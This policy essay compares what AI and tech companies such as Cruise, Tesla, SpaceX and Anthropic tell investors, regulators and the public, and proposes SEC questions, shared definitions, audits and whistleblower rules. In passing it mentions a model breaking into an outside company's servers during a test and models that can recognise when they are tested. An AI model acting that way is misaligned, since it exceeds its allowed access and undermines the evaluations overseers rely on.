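| Anthropic | Governments should require tests; lobbying against a bill that did | General principle and particular bill | Compatible, though waiting for a catastrophe before imposing fines fits its warnings badly |
| SpaceX | No warning about weapons made with Grok; xAI's own tests of that danger | Risk to shareholders and risk to the public | One audience heard less |
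| SpaceX | Musk knew of no naked underage images; SpaceX faced inquiries into sexualised ones | Narrower words in the denial | One audience heard less |
| SpaceX | Changes at xAI are "maturation"; xAI is "being rebuilt from the foundations up" | Same business, within three months | Mild conflict |
| Cruise | The car stopped at once; the full video showed it dragging a pedestrian | Same crash, same day | Conflict |
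| Tesla | Full autonomy within about a year; the software is Level 2 | Forecast and present fact | Mostly compatible |
| Tesla | The driver need do nothing; the product is not autonomous | Same product, months apart | Conflict |
| Some oil companies | A fuel rule is infeasible; the company is ready for it | Same rule, same period | Conflict, unless they expected the EPA to relax the rule |

The conflicts all involve something outsiders could check at least in part, such as a crash, a car feature, a fuel rule or the departure of a company's founders. None of the comparisons about how dangerous a frontier model is showed a clear conflict. Developers may have been more honest about danger than their critics think, but in the cases outsiders can't settle, the company controls the threshold or document needed to settle them. OpenAI had no threshold for long-range autonomy, Anthropic can change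 its threshold for automated research, and OpenAI has not published its investor document.

The companies usually gave the more flattering account to the audience least able to punish them. Cruise gave it to the press and Tesla to car buyers. SpaceX is an exception. It put the gentler account of xAI in a prospectus, the document with the strictest liability, but in words so general that an investor would struggle to prove them false.

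Whether a statement damaged the speaker was a fairly good guide to its truth, but not a perfect one. Cruise's video and Musk's post about rebuilding xAI were embarrassing, and they were more informative than the polished versions. But Tesla's letters to California were accurate even though they helped the company stay clear of the state's permit rules. Dismissing them as self-serving would have been a mistake, so the question about interest and penalty should come last and give way to direct evidence.

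### Companies can answer comparison with vagueness

If outsiders routinely compare a company's documents, the company can protect itself by making them all equally vague. This is the strongest objection to using inconsistency as a check, and the legal advice companies receive partly encourages such vagueness.

Pao and colleagues tell companies to keep a "unified vocabulary map", so that each term means the same thing to the public, investors and regulators, and to document the factual basis for each AI claim before making it. Both steps would help readers. OpenAI, for example, would have had to decide what "autonomously" meant before using the word with customers. But the same lawyers advise plain, non-technical wording in public, so a company could follow all of their advice by defining its terms carefully and then keeping them out of anything an investor or customer reads.

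Candour also carries legal risk. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*). A less forthcoming developer would face less of this risk.

Cybersecurity shows what can happen when a regulator prompts every company to discuss the same risk. In 2011, SEC staff issued guidance on disclosing cyber risks and incidents, which pointed companies to existing rules such as those on risk factors and legal proceedings (SEC, 2023). A 2018 study by He Li, Won Gyun No and Tawei Wang found that companies that warned of cybersecurity risks were more likely to report an incident later, so the warnings were informative. Allmendinger and colleagues, who cite the study, report that this link weakened after the guidance because companies began to disclose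 cyber risks regardless of their exposure.

For example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 companies have poor security and a 20 percent chance of a breach, while the rest have a 2 percent chance. If only those 100 warn investors, a company that warns is ten times as likely to suffer a breach as one that doesn't. If all 1,000 warn, the average chance among them is 3.8 percent, and the warnings no longer help investors tell the companies apart, even though every warning is true and no vaguer than before.

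The weaker link does not prove that companies hid behind boilerplate, and other research suggests that some kept giving investors useful updates. In *Is Cybersecurity Risk Factor Disclosure Informative?*, Chen, Henry and Jiang (2022) matched 279 annual reports that followed a data breach with 279 from similar companies without one. Both groups wrote more about cyber risk over time, but the breached companies added more than the others only after severe breaches. The difference was about the same before and after the 2011 guidance. Share prices fell when a breached company cut its cyber warnings, which suggests that investors notice when a company says less after bad news.

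Chen and colleagues counted words, though, and a longer warning can still be uninformative. They also studied what companies wrote after a breach, while Li and colleagues studied whether warnings predicted one. Both findings can be right, because companies may write more after a breach even if general warnings do little to predict which company will be breached next.

Binding rules have not clearly worked better than guidance. Since the end of 2023, the SEC has required a separate section on cybersecurity in annual reports. Haapamäki and Sihvonen, in *Mandatory cybersecurity disclosure*, analysed 3,440 of these sections and found that a company's past cyber incidents did not affect how long, repetitive or specific its text was. Investors and analysts barely reacted to the sections, possibly because companies had already announced the important news in separate incident reports. Bohn and Schiereck's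 *The Impact of the 2018 SEC Guidance* found that, in healthcare, companies' wording on information security converged within each industry after the SEC issued further guidance.

Some vagueness is also sensible. Business groups warned the SEC that detailed disclosures could show attackers how a company defends itself, and Haapamäki and Sihvonen accept that a company may keep a statement short and general for security reasons. An AI developer has the same reason not to publish which phrasing gets past its safeguards against weapons advice. But that reason does not justify withholding success rates, dates, or whether an incident has happened.

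Companies will probably find it easier to be vague about danger than about ability, because they have to tell customers what their models can do, and benchmark scores and demonstrations sell better than general praise. Comparing a company's statements will therefore keep working best when the company boasts of a specific ability and then says in a safety report that the model lacks it. It will work worst on claims such as "we take safety seriously", which are too vague to compare.

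A developer can tell investors and regulators the same thing and still be wrong. If the investors' allegations against Cruise are true, its "Level 4" label was false for every audience. The problem is worse in AI because the prospectus and the system card usually rest on the same internal tests. If those tests miss a dangerous ability one time in ten, both documents will be wrong together one time in ten, and comparing them won't reveal the missed ability.

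### What happened when the SEC asked about a mismatch

The SEC has already tried asking companies why they told one audience more than another. In September 2021 its staff published the *Sample Letter to Companies Regarding Climate Change Disclosures*, an example of the questions they might send. In the first comment, the staff noted that a company had given "more expansive disclosure" in its corporate social responsibility report than in its SEC filings, and asked what consideration it had given to including the same type of information there. The staff relied on the existing rule against misleading omissions, so they needed no new law, and the letter itself had no legal force.

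The staff often asked this question. Two-thirds of the companies in one early round received it, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Materiality in Recent SEC Comments on Climate Disclosure*. Morrison (2022), in *SEC Climate Disclosure Comment Letters*, thought the SEC was holding companies accountable for the differences, but the companies' replies suggest a weaker effect. Damania, Howard and Lilley, lawyers at Katten, read the letters to 25 companies and found that the companies generally answered that the two documents follow different requirements and promised to keep the matter under review, and that the SEC did not push back.

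It did push back on other questions, and got more information. Nearly all the companies that simply denied any material indirect effect from climate rules or trends received a second letter asking them to support that claim. Some then explained their reasoning or gave figures that outsiders can dispute. One said that it counted a lawsuit as material if it involved at least 1 percent of pre-tax profit. Another put its climate compliance costs at less than 0.1 percent of its selling, general and administrative expenses.

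"Why do these documents differ?" was probably the wrong question, because a company can simply reply that they are different documents. An AI version should quote one claim and ask about it. The SEC could write, for example, "Your system card reports that a model entered an outside company's servers during a test. Your risk factors say this could happen. Has it happened, and how did you decide it was immaterial?" A developer would find it hard to answer that by citing reporting requirements.

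The practice depends on who runs the SEC. The auditors' association CAQ (2024) counted almost 30 companies that received climate questions about their annual reports in 2022 and almost 20 in 2023, although the staff were still asking about separate reports that contained more detail. The present chair wants shorter risk sections and may have little interest in a campaign about AI. Companies could also avoid the question by publishing less outside their annual reports. They could do this with sustainability reports, which were mostly voluntary in the United States, but SB 53 gives large frontier developers much less freedom to do so.

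### Shared definitions

Common definitions would help most with questions that outsiders cannot settle now, such as whether GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy. Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that public authorities could adopt a shared vocabulary built from records of AI incidents, which would at least tie its terms to harms that have occurred.

However, a fixed definition may go out of date within months, and developers would lobby over its wording. They could also tune a model to fall just short of a threshold. Definitions based on something observable, as the SAE levels for cars are, are the most likely to last.

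A less demanding rule would let each company define its own terms but require it to use one definition for all audiences, publish it, and give the version and date whenever it reports a result. Companies would still write lenient definitions, but a developer that loosened a threshold shortly before a release would have to do so publicly, and readers could apply the old version to the new model.

### Letting regulators compare what they receive

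Securities regulators could also receive AI safety reports directly, for example if a developer had to attach its latest system card to its annual report. A document "filed" with the SEC carries more liability than one "furnished", and if a prospectus incorporated the system card, buyers could sue over the card without proving fraud. Lawyers would then cut most of its content. Furnishing the card would avoid most of this and still give the same officials both the developer's safety report and its statements to investors.

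Reports of single events may be more useful than an annual attachment. Allmendinger and colleagues mention a proposal that companies disclose AI incidents on Form 8-K, the SEC's form for urgent news, as they already do for material cyberattacks. An incident report identifies the system and the date, which answers the first two questions of the test. Haapamäki and Sihvonen cite research in which share prices fell after companies announced breaches, especially on that form, while their own study found almost no reaction to the annual statements. The proposal's weakness is that it would cover only "material" incidents. A model breaking into a stranger's server may be alarming but still too small to matter to the shareholders of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

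Much of what developers tell the states is confidential, but the drug industry offers a precedent for sharing such information between regulators. On 31 August 2026 the SEC and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) announced a three-year agreement to share information (SEC 2026). According to Goodwin's *FDA and SEC Announce MOU to Increase Collaboration Between the Agencies* (2026), the SEC may use nonpublic FDA records both in enforcement and when it reviews prospectuses and annual reports. Under the safeguards described in Reed Smith's *Your Regulators Are Talking*, requests must go through named officials, the FDA keeps back legally protected trade secrets, and neither agency may pass on what it receives without the other's written consent.

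The SEC and the FDA have worked together on a smaller scale since 2004, when the SEC's enforcement director said that companies can harm investors by misrepresenting the status of an FDA review. Goodwin's *A Direct Line Between Regulators* (2026) lists the kinds of mismatch the SEC has pursued. For example, companies raised money without disclosing that the FDA had halted a trial, and executives described a meeting with the FDA as positive when it had raised serious objections.

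McDermott's *SEC enforcement trends for companies in 2026* gives a full example. A company licensed a drug that had failed a trial meant to show it was better than the existing treatment. It reanalysed the same trial to argue that the drug was no worse, and switched the main measure from how long patients lived to how long they went without their disease progressing. The FDA told executives that it would reject an application without a new trial. When the company announced the rejection, its share price fell about 31 percent. The company paid $1.5 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings, and the SEC sued three individuals.

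This worked because the FDA had given the company a verdict, which the SEC could compare with what the company told investors. AI offices produce nothing similar. Developers send California and New York their own summaries, and state law does not require officials to reply with a judgement. From those summaries, the SEC could learn whether a developer had told investors the same thing, which is less useful. If a state office had to say in writing where it doubted a developer's assessment, its record would be much closer to the FDA's. That would require expert staff, who are scarce and expensive.

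New York's law already allows the summaries to be shared with the SEC. The main drawback is that developers would write them for a hostile reader. A safety team that now admits to a worrying test result might let lawyers soften it if the SEC could see it. Developers are already barred from misleading the states, but an honest summary can still be guarded. The SEC could reduce this effect by using the summaries to check only factual claims, such as whether an incident occurred, and not estimates of risk. Trade secrets are a harder problem, because a developer could claim that its test methods are secret, and a test result means little without the method.

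This kind of sharing raises the expected penalty for telling two audiences different things, without publishing anything that could help an attacker. Regulators can also easily check what companies tell investors. Reed Smith expects FDA experts to examine drug companies' statements to investors more closely. A California official could do the same today by reading the sentence in Anthropic's public prospectus about "imminently" meeting its threshold and asking for the estimates behind it.

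### Auditors and whistleblowers

Outside audits are the most direct way to catch a developer that is consistently wrong. Illinois enacted a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state requirement of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. If a company's own tests miss a dangerous ability one time in ten, and an auditor's tests do too for unrelated reasons, both will miss it only one time in a hundred. The benefit is smaller if the auditor uses the developer's methods, and both sets of tests may fail if the model can recognise a test.

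In financial auditing, the company pays the auditor and can replace it, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Few organisations have the skill to audit a frontier model. An auditor that checks only whether a developer followed its own safety framework will also approve a weak framework that the developer followed faithfully. Fixed terms for auditors, or a regulator that assigns them, could partly solve some of these problems. The auditor could also check whether the company's statements to investors and customers match the evidence it has already seen, which would add little work.

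Companies seem to respond when findings about them are public. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research that found injuries at American mines fell after operators had to put their safety records in financial filings, and a study in which AI companies narrowed their systems' error gaps after an independent audit made the gaps public. Neither finding concerns catastrophic risk. An audit that only the regulator sees can still catch a lie, but it puts less pressure on the company.

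Whistleblowers can supply information that auditors and regulators don't know to ask for, as former employees did for the investors who sued over Cruise. California's SB 53 forbids developers to punish staff who report a breach of the law, and a misleading statement about catastrophic risk would be a breach. But it protects only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. The person who notices a mismatch may well work in finance or sales and have seen both the investor presentation and an internal test result.

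Extending the protection to all staff would bring more mistaken complaints, since most employees see only part of the evidence, and would raise the chance of security-sensitive leaks. Channels that lead to officials rather than the press limit the risk of leaks. The SEC pays whistleblowers between 10 and 30 percent of what it collects in cases with penalties above $1 million, so an employee who can show that a company deceived its investors has a financial reason to come forward. SB 53 offers no such reward to someone who can show only that a company deceived the state. Lawmakers could add one, though a share of a $1 million fine would be small compensation for losing a job at a leading laboratory.

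### A prospectus for public risks

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, proposes that Anthropic file a "Public Risk Statement" in addition to a prospectus. He writes that the modern prospectus grew out of the railway manias and tells investors what could go wrong for them. The new statement would describe how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else.

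Chakravorti has built a register of 103 AI risks with the charity Oxfam, which records how severe each one is, who bore the cost and whether a remedy exists. He suggests comparing it with the prospectus to find what Anthropic left out. He says the company mentions overreliance on AI once, in passing, and never mentions deskilling, the loss of ability among people who rely on machines. The new statement would explain who checks the AI's work, and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it. He argues that shareholders need this too, since a customer's productivity gain looks smaller after counting the cost of checking.

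The proposal would address an omission in several rows of the table, where a company discussed risks to shareholders but not risks to the public. It would also make omissions easier to judge, because a company required to address public harms could no longer reply that the document was for investors. However, some of Chakravorti's examples fit a single company poorly. They include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills eroded, and a Kenyan worker who labelled toxic content. Anthropic did not build the Dutch algorithm, and the Kenyan case comes from an article about OpenAI. Without a rule about which harms a developer must answer for, a public statement would end up covering the whole industry.

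The larger difficulty is enforcement. The legal basis for Chakravorti's argument is that Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation, which must report periodically on how it has served the people its conduct affects. OpenAI is one too, so the same argument would apply to it. But Delaware lets only shareholders with substantial holdings sue over the duty to weigh the public's interests. Someone harmed by a model would have no claim under that law, even if the statement was false. To give the document the weight of a prospectus, a legislature would have to let a public authority penalise false statements in it, as California and New York have done for catastrophic risk, and extend that power to the ordinary harms Chakravorti lists.
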